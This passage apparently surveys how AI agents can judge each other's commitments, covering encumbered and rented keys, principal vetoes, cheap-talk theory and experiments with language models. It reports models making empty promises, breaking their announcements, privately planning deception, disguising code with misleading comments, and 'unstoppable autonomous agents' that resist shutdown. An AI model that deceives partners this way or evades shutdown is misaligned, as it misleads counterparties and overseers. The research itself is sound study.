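Even if B is sure that each key belongs to a different party, someone else may control how that party uses it. Suppose B asks A to prove that it knows its key by signing a fresh random number. A's key might be locked in protected hardware that signs anything A likes, except that it signs reservations with this supplier only if a rival company approves. A would still pass B's test, because the hardware would sign the random number without the rival's approval.

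*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, calls such a key *encumbered*. In its main example, a voter locks her key in hardware that will sign a ballot only for Bob. She can then sell a briber an enforceable promise that if she votes, she will vote for Bob. She can still use the key for everything else, including spending her own money. A group of people can encumber a key without special hardware if each holds part of it and they sign messages jointly.

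The usual proof of knowledge misses this because cryptographers define "knowing" a secret to mean that a suitable program with access to the prover could extract the secret. This definition treats A and its hardware as a single prover, which has the key even if A can never see it.

Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger proof, which A can complete only by passing its key through a channel on which it could read the key. They describe two versions:

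- A gives its key to a program in protected hardware that will reveal the key to A on request. The hardware attests to this. The proof assumes that nobody can practically run one protected area inside another, since the outer one could hide the key from A.
- A solves a puzzle that requires so many hashes that it needs a Bitcoin mining chip to finish in time. These chips accept only unencrypted input, and the inputs very probably reveal the key to anyone watching them.

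*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) replaces the huge number of hashes with a smaller number that the prover must compute one after another. Honest users might then need only ordinary computers. A group that shares a key would struggle, because its members would have to exchange messages throughout the long sequence. A memory-intensive variant protects better against keys locked in hardware.

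These proofs could also fix a weakness in the designated-verifier proofs described earlier, which stop working if A can show that its key is locked away. The supplier could require A to prove complete knowledge of its key before sending A a designated-verifier proof. Austgen and colleagues suggest in their work on vote buying that organisations could require the same of voters.

A proof of complete knowledge shows that A could have copied its whole key, so nobody can reliably restrict how A uses it. The proof doesn't show that A alone controls the key, because A, or whoever created the key, may have given a copy to someone else, who could then sign messages that B can't tell apart from A's.

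Sometimes B would prefer A's key to be encumbered. If hardware holds the only copy of the key and can sign only messages that a published rule allows, the restriction commits A to that rule. A proof of complete knowledge would show B that A could bypass the restriction. B should therefore ask for such a proof when it wants A's free opinion, as in a vote or a review, and for attestation of the rule when it wants A to be bound by it.

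### Renting out a reputation

Hidden control also lets people rent out a good reputation. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that lets owners rent out, share or restrict their keys under conditions that outsiders can't see. This undermines the assumption that each key has one owner. It also affects tokens meant to be non-transferable, such as certificates of a person's achievements, because the holder can rent out the key instead.

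Suppose a supplier has built up an excellent record over two years. If it sold its ERC-8004 entry, B could find the sale on the ledger. But if it rented out its key for a week, B would see the same entry, the same owner and valid signatures while a stranger negotiated the order. The hardware could prevent the stranger from spending the supplier's money, so by lending the key the supplier might risk only its reputation if the order went wrong. Better reviews would not solve this problem, since every review might honestly describe dealings with the key's previous user.

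### Who can overrule the agent

An agent may sign an order that its principal then cancels. B can't tell from an ERC-8004 entry whether the principal can do this. The entry shows which account owns the agent, but the rules for approving or cancelling its decisions may be private. By default, payments to the agent go to the owner's account, so the owner can spend money that B thinks of as the agent's.

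How much B learns from a signature depends on who can use the key:

| Who can use A's key | What a signature on an order shows B | How the principal can stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| The principal only | The principal approved the order | By not signing |
| The agent and the principal | At least one of them approved it | By signing a cancellation, if the supplier accepts one |
| A fixed program in protected hardware | The program's conditions for signing were met | By switching off the machine before it signs |

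The entries in the middle column assume that nobody has stolen or copied the key.

B needs at least a 3/4 chance that A will reserve. Even if B is certain that A's agent will decide to reserve, B should hold back if it thinks the chance of the principal overruling the agent is more than 1/4. A public rule about who can cancel, and until when, would remove some of this doubt.

For example, A could sign through a smart contract that gives the principal an hour to veto each order. If A signs at one o'clock and B doesn't have to decide until three, B can check on the ledger that the veto period has passed. The principal has had a chance to catch a mistake, and B no longer has to guess whether it will intervene. This works only if the contract controls the order, because otherwise the principal could cancel through the supplier's website.

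Removing the principal's power entirely would make A's promises more reliable but A's mistakes harder to stop. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", though they leave open which of these threats are realistic. An agent can open blockchain accounts without registering, and its payments are irreversible. If its program ran on hardware in several places, switching off one machine would not stop it.

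Because B doesn't need A to be unstoppable in general, the principal could put just the money for one reservation into a contract that the principal can't cancel, while keeping the power to shut down the agent and control the rest of its funds.

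## Why a known commitment is not knowledge of the agent's intention

Suppose A posts "I will reserve" on a ledger that both agents check, and signs it with a key that B knows is A's. B wants to conclude that A intends to reserve and will do so. (For software, an intention can mean the plan that will determine what the agent does if nothing changes.) B needs seven premises to get from the posted statement to that conclusion.

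| Premise | What supports it | How it can fail | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is on record | A final ledger entry | A reorganisation removes it | Wait longer before relying on it |
| Both agents know that it is | Automatic checks that both agents know about | B's data provider has an old copy | Use a contract that binds A only once B has signed too |
| A made the statement | A's signature | Someone has stolen or rented A's key | Lock the key in hardware that signs only for A's program |
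| A understood it | An agreed message format | A promises something its software cannot do | Check A's tools before accepting the promise |
| A means to comply | A deposit that A loses if it doesn't | A would say the same whatever it planned | Make the deposit large enough to outweigh any likely gain |
| A will still mean to at the deadline | A fixed rule in A's attested program | Someone else tells A to drop the promise | Accept a release only if B has signed it |
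| The commitment covers every action that matters | A contract that controls the payment | A reserves, then cancels on the supplier's website | Choose a supplier that accepts cancellations only through the contract |

Making A's statement common knowledge strengthens only the premise that both agents know of it. If B gives each premise a probability of 0.96, given the ones above it, the probability that all seven hold is about 0.751, barely more than the 3/4 that B needs. At 0.95 each, it is about 0.698, which is below that threshold. A might still reserve if one of the premises failed, but B could not infer from the statement that A would.

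### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent cannot keep because of how it is set up. For example, a chatbot without a scheduling tool may say "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it will not run again until the user writes.

Four small open models were given 293 requests of this kind, with no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of replies, the model promised something it could not do or claimed to have done something it had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded the replies. Human graders were more lenient, and counting every such disagreement in the models' favour would lower the figure to 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its own replies, but it graded those too.

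Telling the open models when they would run reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. This information made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because it did not get them to use the tool. A separate program that flagged bad replies for the same model to rewrite worked better, but rewriting could only remove a false promise, not carry it out.

A has the same problem, even if it is sincere, when it promises to reserve once the supplier confirms its price but nothing will restart A when the confirmation arrives. B could detect this in advance by checking A's set-up, for example with an attestation that covers A's tools and scheduler.

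An agent may also misdescribe what it is promising. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from games in which language models could cooperate or defect. In one, Claude described a pair of defections as cooperation. In another, it proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while the other player cooperated. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also promised or called for cooperation in some rounds, and mutual cooperation followed. These exchanges were selected, so they do not show how often each behavior occurs.

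*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that the same words can mean different things to two agents, even when both understand them. A and B could agree on a fixed format for stating the quantity, supplier and deadline. B would then know what A had promised, but not whether A's program connects that message to the right action.

### When an agent would make the same promise either way

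B may learn nothing about A's intention from a clear promise, even one that A is able to keep. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an announced plan carries no information if the speaker gains from being believed regardless of what it plans to do.

His argument does not apply to the joint order as described so far. Holding back gives A 3 whatever B does, so if A plans to hold back, it gains nothing by misleading B. But suppose conditions are good and a reservation by B would lead the supplier to cut its prices for everyone. A's payoffs might then be:

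| A's choice | B reserves | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 3.5 | 3 |

A now wants B to reserve whether or not A plans to, so A would say "I will reserve" either way. If B thought A was 60% likely to reserve before hearing this, B should still think so afterwards.

B also needs more confidence than before. If its payoffs are symmetric and p is the probability that A reserves, B does better by reserving only when

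4p > 3.5p + 3(1 − p),

which means that p is more than 6/7, or about 0.857.

The message becomes informative if some agents refuse to lie. Suppose half of the agents that plan to hold back would not say "I will reserve". Hearing it then raises B's estimate that the sender will reserve from 0.6 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which is still too low for B to reserve. B should reserve only if more than three-quarters of the agents that plan to hold back would refuse to lie.

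Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a message credible. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. With the new payoffs, "I will reserve" is self-committing, because if B reserves, A does best by reserving too. It is not self-signaling, because A would want B to believe it even if it were false.

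Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that the strength of the argument may depend on timing. It is compelling if A chooses its action before its message. The case is less clear if A speaks first, because an agent that expects to be believed then does best by doing what it said it would do.

### Experiments with people

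*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument on pairs of people who each announced a choice and then made one. In both main games, each player got 1,000 points if both took a risk, and a player who took it alone got nothing.

| | Safe choice pays the same whatever the other does | Safe choice pays more if the other takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
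| Payoff from the safe choice | 800 | 900 or 700 |
| Both took the risk, without announcements | 2% of the time | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both took the risk after both had said they would | 137 of 148 times (93%) | 32 of 130 times (25%) |

The first game has the same structure as the original joint order, and the second matches the version with the price cut. A small change in payoffs made announcements much less reliable, as Aumann's argument predicts, though they still had some effect.

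*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) found much better results in games of the second kind when only one player sent a message. Senders who announced the risky choice before acting then made it 94% of the time. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, those who announced the risky choice had made it only 52% of the time. Without messages, players made it 35% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 52%.

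Charness also had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, where senders announced cooperation 80% of the time but 90% of all choices were defections. This suggests that the 94% does not simply reflect a general habit of honesty.

Farrell's point about timing raises a problem for software, because A's operator can decide in advance both what A will say and what it will do. In that case, A has effectively chosen its action before it speaks, and B would have little reason to expect the result that Charness found when people spoke first. Knowing that A's program leaves the decision open until after the exchange would help B, but B would need to inspect the program to learn that.

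### What language models announce and what they do

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on six games. They told each model its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

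Many of these departures were harmless. On average, models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. Most models' explanations showed little or no sign that the models recognised they were breaking a promise.

The models had not chosen these announcements, so the experiment shows how little weight they gave to a promise attributed to them, but not whether they mean the promises they make themselves. They were also instructed to maximise their own payoff.

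In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action.

How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in one and 96.7% in another, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. B may therefore learn little from A's good record in one kind of deal about how A will act in a different kind.

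The game closest to the joint order is Weakest Link, in which the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. An agent gains nothing if the others make more effort than it does, so it has little reason to mislead them. Claude kept every announcement. GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round and 11% in the last, while Llama broke 72% in the first and 10% in the last. If B will deal with A only once, it should give more weight to the first-round figures.

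In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. But a model's written plan may not reflect what determines its choice. The researchers also asked for the planned action and the planned announcement separately, which may have encouraged the agents to make them differ.

Even a private plan did not always predict the action. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must take a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. If B had seen a plan to keep the promise, it could still have been wrong about what GPT-5.2 would do.

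A broken announcement can also be informative. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Anyone who knew this pattern could have predicted their orders by reversing what they said. B needs a reliable link between A's words and A's actions. Honesty is the most convenient such link, but B could also rely on A consistently doing the opposite of what it announces.

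Llama acted as if the other agents' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. When one Llama agent played the same game with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned an average of 0.82 and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. All the announcements were public, but the agents still did not share a view of how far to rely on them.

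### A sincere promise can lapse

A may intend to reserve when it makes the promise but no longer intend to when the time comes. In the meantime, a rival may make a better offer, A's operator may install a new version of A, or someone may persuade A that the promise no longer applies.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) used a scripted workplace chat to test whether models follow the rule that only the recipient of a promise should be able to release the agent from it. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who told them to reinstate a promise.

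Suppose A sincerely promises B at noon to make a reservation for their joint order. At one o'clock, a rival's agent writes to A, "B no longer needs the joint order," and A drops the plan, even though nobody has changed its program. A fixed rule that only a message signed by B can release A from the promise would prevent this, provided the language model could not override the rule.

### Private beliefs or public commitments

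Designers of agent communication languages faced a related problem in the 1990s. These languages were meant to let software agents from different makers exchange requests, offers and promises, so the designers had to specify what each type of message meant.

Early standards defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, under the standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an agent that agrees to do something informs the receiver that it intends to do it, and an agent may inform another only of what it believes. If A agreed to reserve without intending to, it would violate the standard, but B would have no way to tell.

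Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, noted that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate. He called for a shift in focus from the internal workings of individual agents to their interactions. Singh (1999) argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not suit independent agents of different designs, because nobody can determine those states in a uniform way. Michael Wooldridge similarly objected that checking whether an agent complied would require a general method for working out from its program what it believed and intended.

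Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When agent A agrees to reserve something, it becomes committed to agent B to do so. Tang and colleagues build on this by specifying who owes the action, to whom, what triggers it, when it is due and what would release the agent. Anyone with the relevant records can then check whether A kept the commitment.

They can do so only after the deadline, and B has to decide before it. Singh's approach lets others judge A's conduct without knowing what A intended, but B still has to predict that conduct. Language models can write out their plans in ordinary words, which the agents of the 1990s generally could not, but the experiments with private plans suggest that this does not solve the problem.

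Geurts (2019) takes a similar view of human communication in *Communication as commitment sharing*. He argues that people communicate mainly to negotiate commitments, rather than to convey their beliefs and intentions. In every *speech act*, such as a promise, a question or an assertion, the speaker makes a commitment to the hearer to act in line with some content, so that they can coordinate their actions.

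*Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019), a commentary on Geurts, sets out the rival view, intentionalism. On this view, a speech act is an action performed with a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect the hearer in a certain way. B does not have to decide between the two views, because a communicative intention is different from an intention to reserve. If A lies when it says "I will reserve", it intends B to believe this but does not intend to reserve.

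The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Barney, who tells Betty, "I'll feed the cat." It becomes common ground between them that he said so, expressed an intention and took on a commitment. But Barney may not have had the intention he expressed, and A may likewise not intend to reserve when it announces that it will.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

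A public commitment can differ greatly from what the people who made it intended, as the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows. Thieves took ether worth about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required signatures from several people. The attackers had tampered with the web page the signers used to prepare transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the data they signed handed control of the wallet to the attackers' program. The signatures were valid, so the blockchain carried out the instruction.

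The record was genuine, signed with the right keys and visible to everyone, but the signers had not understood what they were approving. Requiring several signatures did not help, because the signers relied on the same compromised page. A separate device could have shown them the transaction's real effect in plain terms. An AI agent needs a similar check if it signs data prepared by a tool that an attacker might control.

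*Intent mandates*, part of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, raise a different problem. A user signs a mandate that describes what an agent may buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The agent can then make the purchase while the user is absent, and the merchant has evidence that the user authorised it.

Despite the name, the mandate does not record the agent's intention. It supports only this sentence:

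*The holder of the user's key authorised purchases on these terms.*

Suppose A's principal signs a mandate allowing A to reserve up to 100 units by Friday at no more than 50 each. B can verify that A has permission to reserve. But A would stay within the mandate if it reserved one unit or none, so B cannot infer that A will place its share of the order.

The mandate may not capture the principal's intention either. The principal might have wanted delivery by the end of the month but forgotten to say so. A could then order goods that arrive too late and still comply with the signed terms. The protocol reduces this risk when the user is present by letting the user sign a *cart mandate* for the exact items and price. That signature approves a particular purchase but does not oblige the agent to make it.

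### When a contract makes intention irrelevant

The strongest reply is that B doesn't need to know A's intention if A cannot act on a different one. Ciliberto and colleagues made this argument about contracts that prevent a breach instead of punishing it.

Suppose the supplier accepts reservations directly from a smart contract. A deposits its fee, and the contract places the reservation as soon as the supplier's undertaking is final. After that deposit, it makes no difference whether A understood the promise, meant it or later changed its mind. To reserve safely, B needs to check only that the contract, the undertaking and the supplier's acceptance of such reservations are in order.

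This also answers Aumann's argument. An agent that planned to hold back might say "I will reserve", but it would not deposit the fee, because the deposit would force it to reserve.

The reply applies only to what the contract controls. If the supplier lets customers cancel by email, the contract can place A's reservation but cannot stop A from cancelling it. As with a principal that might overrule its agent, B should hold back if it thinks the chance that A will cancel in time to spoil the joint order is more than 1/4. B has to estimate this chance from what it knows of A's incentives and past conduct, just as it would without a contract.

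Some parts of a deal are also hard to write into a program. The joint order might require A to share honest sales forecasts or to help sort out a late delivery. A contract can pay for a file labelled "forecast", but it cannot easily verify that A made an honest effort to prepare it.

Even if the contract appears to cover everything, A may have written it, so A's intention may still matter. If A wants to exploit B, it has a reason to hide a loophole in the code that it would not have if it wanted the joint order to succeed. Unless B is sure it has found every loophole, its confidence in the contract depends partly on why it thinks A offered those terms.

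## Experiments with AI agents that can bind themselves

Researchers have begun to test how language models use binding contracts. In these experiments, the software that runs the game enforces every commitment, so the results show how agents use contracts that have no loopholes and can't be broken.

### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models in four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off:

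- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- **Public Goods.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
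- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each one to maximise its own points. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions, some in the plain games and the rest with one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.
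- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's past actions. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator follows a published plan that depends on how many players have delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players agree to pay one another amounts that depend on what each of them does.

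For mediation and contracts, each agent designed a proposal. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most approvals won. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it, while each agent decided for itself whether to delegate to the mediator.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, the percentage is also the share of cooperative choices, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total payoff.

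| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

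Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others. Payoffs rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 2% with no mechanism.

### Why contracts and mediation did best

In theory, repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among selfish players. Players have less to work out with contracts and mediation, because a good proposal makes the right choice easy to see.

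Suppose a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so it doesn't have to predict its partner's choice.

A mediator can do almost as well by cooperating if both players delegate to it and defecting if only one does. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner acts alone, delegating has the same effect as defecting, which is the best reply.

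The models often found designs like these. Under 94% of the contracts proposed in Public Goods and 81% of those proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was at least as good as defection whatever the others did. One good proposal was usually enough, because the agents could recognise it and vote for it.

With reputation, a player has to judge how a stranger will respond to its record. A language model graded the agents' reasoning and flagged doubts about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions made under reputation. Showing more of the record made the results worse, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the agents may handle long histories badly.

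GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. With mediators, GPT-4o averaged 24% on the scale above and Qwen3-30B 58%, while the other models averaged 76% to 87%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice, then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Claude used mediators well but averaged only 56% with contracts, partly because it was sometimes too generous to players that defected.

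Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, a coordination problem like the joint order, in which full cooperation pays 5. The ranking was almost the reverse:

| Mechanism | Average payoff in Stag Hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 4.89 |
| Reputation | 4.96 |

Cooperation in Stag Hunt is worthwhile without a payment if players expect it from their partner, and a good record can give them reason to. Contracts also seem to have been too complicated for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which averaged only 3.53 each with them. A and B might therefore gain more from reliable information about each other than from a new payment scheme.

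### Stopping a bank run

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies larger groups in which each agent's decision affects the others. In its bank run, fifteen depositors each have about 1 unit in a bank. Over twelve rounds, each can leave its money in or withdraw it. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, while staying to the end pays 1.114 per unit if the bank survives. The bank must sell assets at a loss to pay for withdrawals, and it fails once depositors have withdrawn more than 8.48 of the 15 units.

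If the bank fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 per unit. A depositor that expects this payout in a failure should stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving. Like A and B, it has to estimate what the others will do.

Fu and colleagues also tested eight lenders deciding whether to renew a borrower's loans, and fifteen backers deciding whether to fund a project that needed fourteen of them. They compared a baseline, in which agents could neither communicate nor commit, with three mechanisms:

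- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or project founder offers money to agents that bind themselves to stay. They cannot leave early.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank, borrower or founder asks agents to bind themselves for nothing. They can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Coalitions.** The depositors, lenders or backers organise themselves. Members can see who has joined and how much money they have committed, and can vote to tell outsiders the total.

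Each percentage in the table comes from 35 runs, five with each of seven models.

| Successful runs | Baseline | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays everyone | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than payment. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception, as its project launched in all five runs with paid commitments and in none of the runs under the other three conditions.

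It's also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from information. If coalition members hold at least 6.52 of the 15 units and don't leave, the other depositors cannot withdraw enough to make the bank fail, whether or not they know the coalition exists. In the experiment, coalitions committed 11.9 units on average, so the restriction alone could have saved many of the banks.

Information about others' commitments may still have made uncommitted depositors less likely to withdraw. They reported a withdrawal probability of around 20% when others could form a coalition, but the figure rose towards 53% without any mechanism. One uncommitted depositor, told of a certified commitment of 5.604 units under an unpaid agreement, put its chance of withdrawing at 5%. It also mentioned that nobody had withdrawn, so the bank's condition may have reassured it as much as the announcement did.

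Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms combine binding contracts with more timely information, and they leave separating the two to later work. Their baseline prompt for the bank run also differed by telling depositors that a commitment was only a promise, although the depositors had no way to make one.

Every agent in a run used the same model, which may have made coordination easier. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

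### Language models that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium requires agents that can understand one another's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability in language models, using 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. The test did not cover how a program would respond to defection, which B would also want to know about A's program.

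In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. They played ten matches, rewriting their programs before each one. An agent could read its opponent's program from the previous match, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play.

The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied more on the opponent's past moves. The agents could have made commitments that depended on each other's code, but they mostly switched to ordinary reciprocity.

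Some agents had instructions to deceive when it helped them. One planned a program that would simulate its opponent's next move, and told the model writing the code to make it look like a simple rule. The agent suggested harmless-sounding function names and misleading comments. An opponent could have the complete program and still misjudge it. Overall, though, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

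Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both players cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The cooperation may not have come from comparing code, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and copying the opponent's last move when the comparison was unclear.

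*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. This would avoid the need for formal proofs like FairBot's, but the agent would rely on an interpretation that could be wrong.

### Do models keep track of what others know?

An agent can benefit from common knowledge only if it distinguishes what it knows from what its partner knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a word game. Two copies of a model each play a person with a particular job and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating.

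For example, a baker and a nurse might see "oven", "syringe", "gloves" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "gloves" is a sensible choice because it suits both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's job, both should choose "syringe", since the nurse has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, "house" is best because it doesn't depend on either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the 14 models chose it only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other, often because the better-informed player didn't take into account that its partner knew less. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew.

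A model that makes this mistake could treat a private message as if everyone had seen it. It might then reserve when it should hold back, and a public announcement would seem to make no difference.

Rocca and colleagues varied which players knew each other's jobs, but always told both players who knew what, so the structure of the game was common knowledge throughout. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* uses almost the opposite arrangement, in which agents share a memory store that their instructions present as a private convenience. The paper examines whether they coordinate through the store without anyone suggesting it.

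### A direct test of common knowledge

None of these experiments isolates the effect of common knowledge. To do that, researchers would have to give agents the same message privately and publicly, and keep everything else the same.

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) ran a test of this kind with people. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. Some learned the payoffs privately, some from a messenger who also informed the partner, and some from a loudspeaker that both could hear. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition.

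The joint order could serve as a similar test for AI agents. Each agent would get a notice that the supplier was bound and conditions were good, with one of these additions:

| Version | What the prompt adds for A | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| Private | B has a 60% chance of having received this notice | Hold back |
| Shared | B has this notice but thinks there is only a 60% chance that you do | Hold back |
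| Public | You and B both have this notice, and both prompts say so | Reserve if it expects B to |

In the private version, 40% of notices would actually have to go missing for the prompt to be true. For the same reason, an agent with the shared version would play against one with the private version. The researchers would compare only agents that had received the notice, and would also ask each agent how likely its partner was to reserve. If agents reserved equally often in all three versions, these estimates could help show whether they had overlooked their partner's ignorance.

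In a second set of runs, both agents could already know that conditions are good, and a message that B has irrevocably bound itself to reserve could replace the notice. A should then reserve in every version, because it only needs to know that B is bound. If public messages helped as much here as in the first set, agents might just be treating "public" as a sign of cooperation.

The researchers would need more than the five runs per model that Fu and colleagues used. Even if all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends from 57% to 100%. With about 93 independent runs of each version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reservations from 50% to 70%.

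### What the experiments provide for free

Agents outside a laboratory would have to get from real institutions and technology what the experimenters simply guarantee.

| In the experiments | What a real system would need |
|---|---|
| The software blocks any action that breaks a commitment | A contract that controls every action that matters |
| Certified disclosures are always true | A reliable oracle for facts from outside the ledger |
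| The terms appear in each agent's prompt | Agents that check the ledger, and know that the others do |
| The program an agent shows is the one that plays | Attestation, or one trusted computer that runs both programs |
| Each player has one fixed identity | A check on who controls each account |
| The rules list all the payoffs | Some protection against secret side contracts |

Identity matters even when agents are choosing a contract. In *CoopEval*, each agent has one vote on the proposals. On a public ledger, an agent could create extra accounts and use them to vote for its own proposal, though the other agents could still refuse to sign the contract.

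Slower commitments could also weaken the results. Fu and colleagues' agents could learn of a new commitment before making their financial decision in the same round. In the loan experiment, 26 of the 29 baseline failures happened before the borrower's first assets matured. If agents made decisions every minute but recorded their commitments on a ledger as slow as Ethereum, lenders might demand their money back before the commitment meant to reassure them was final.
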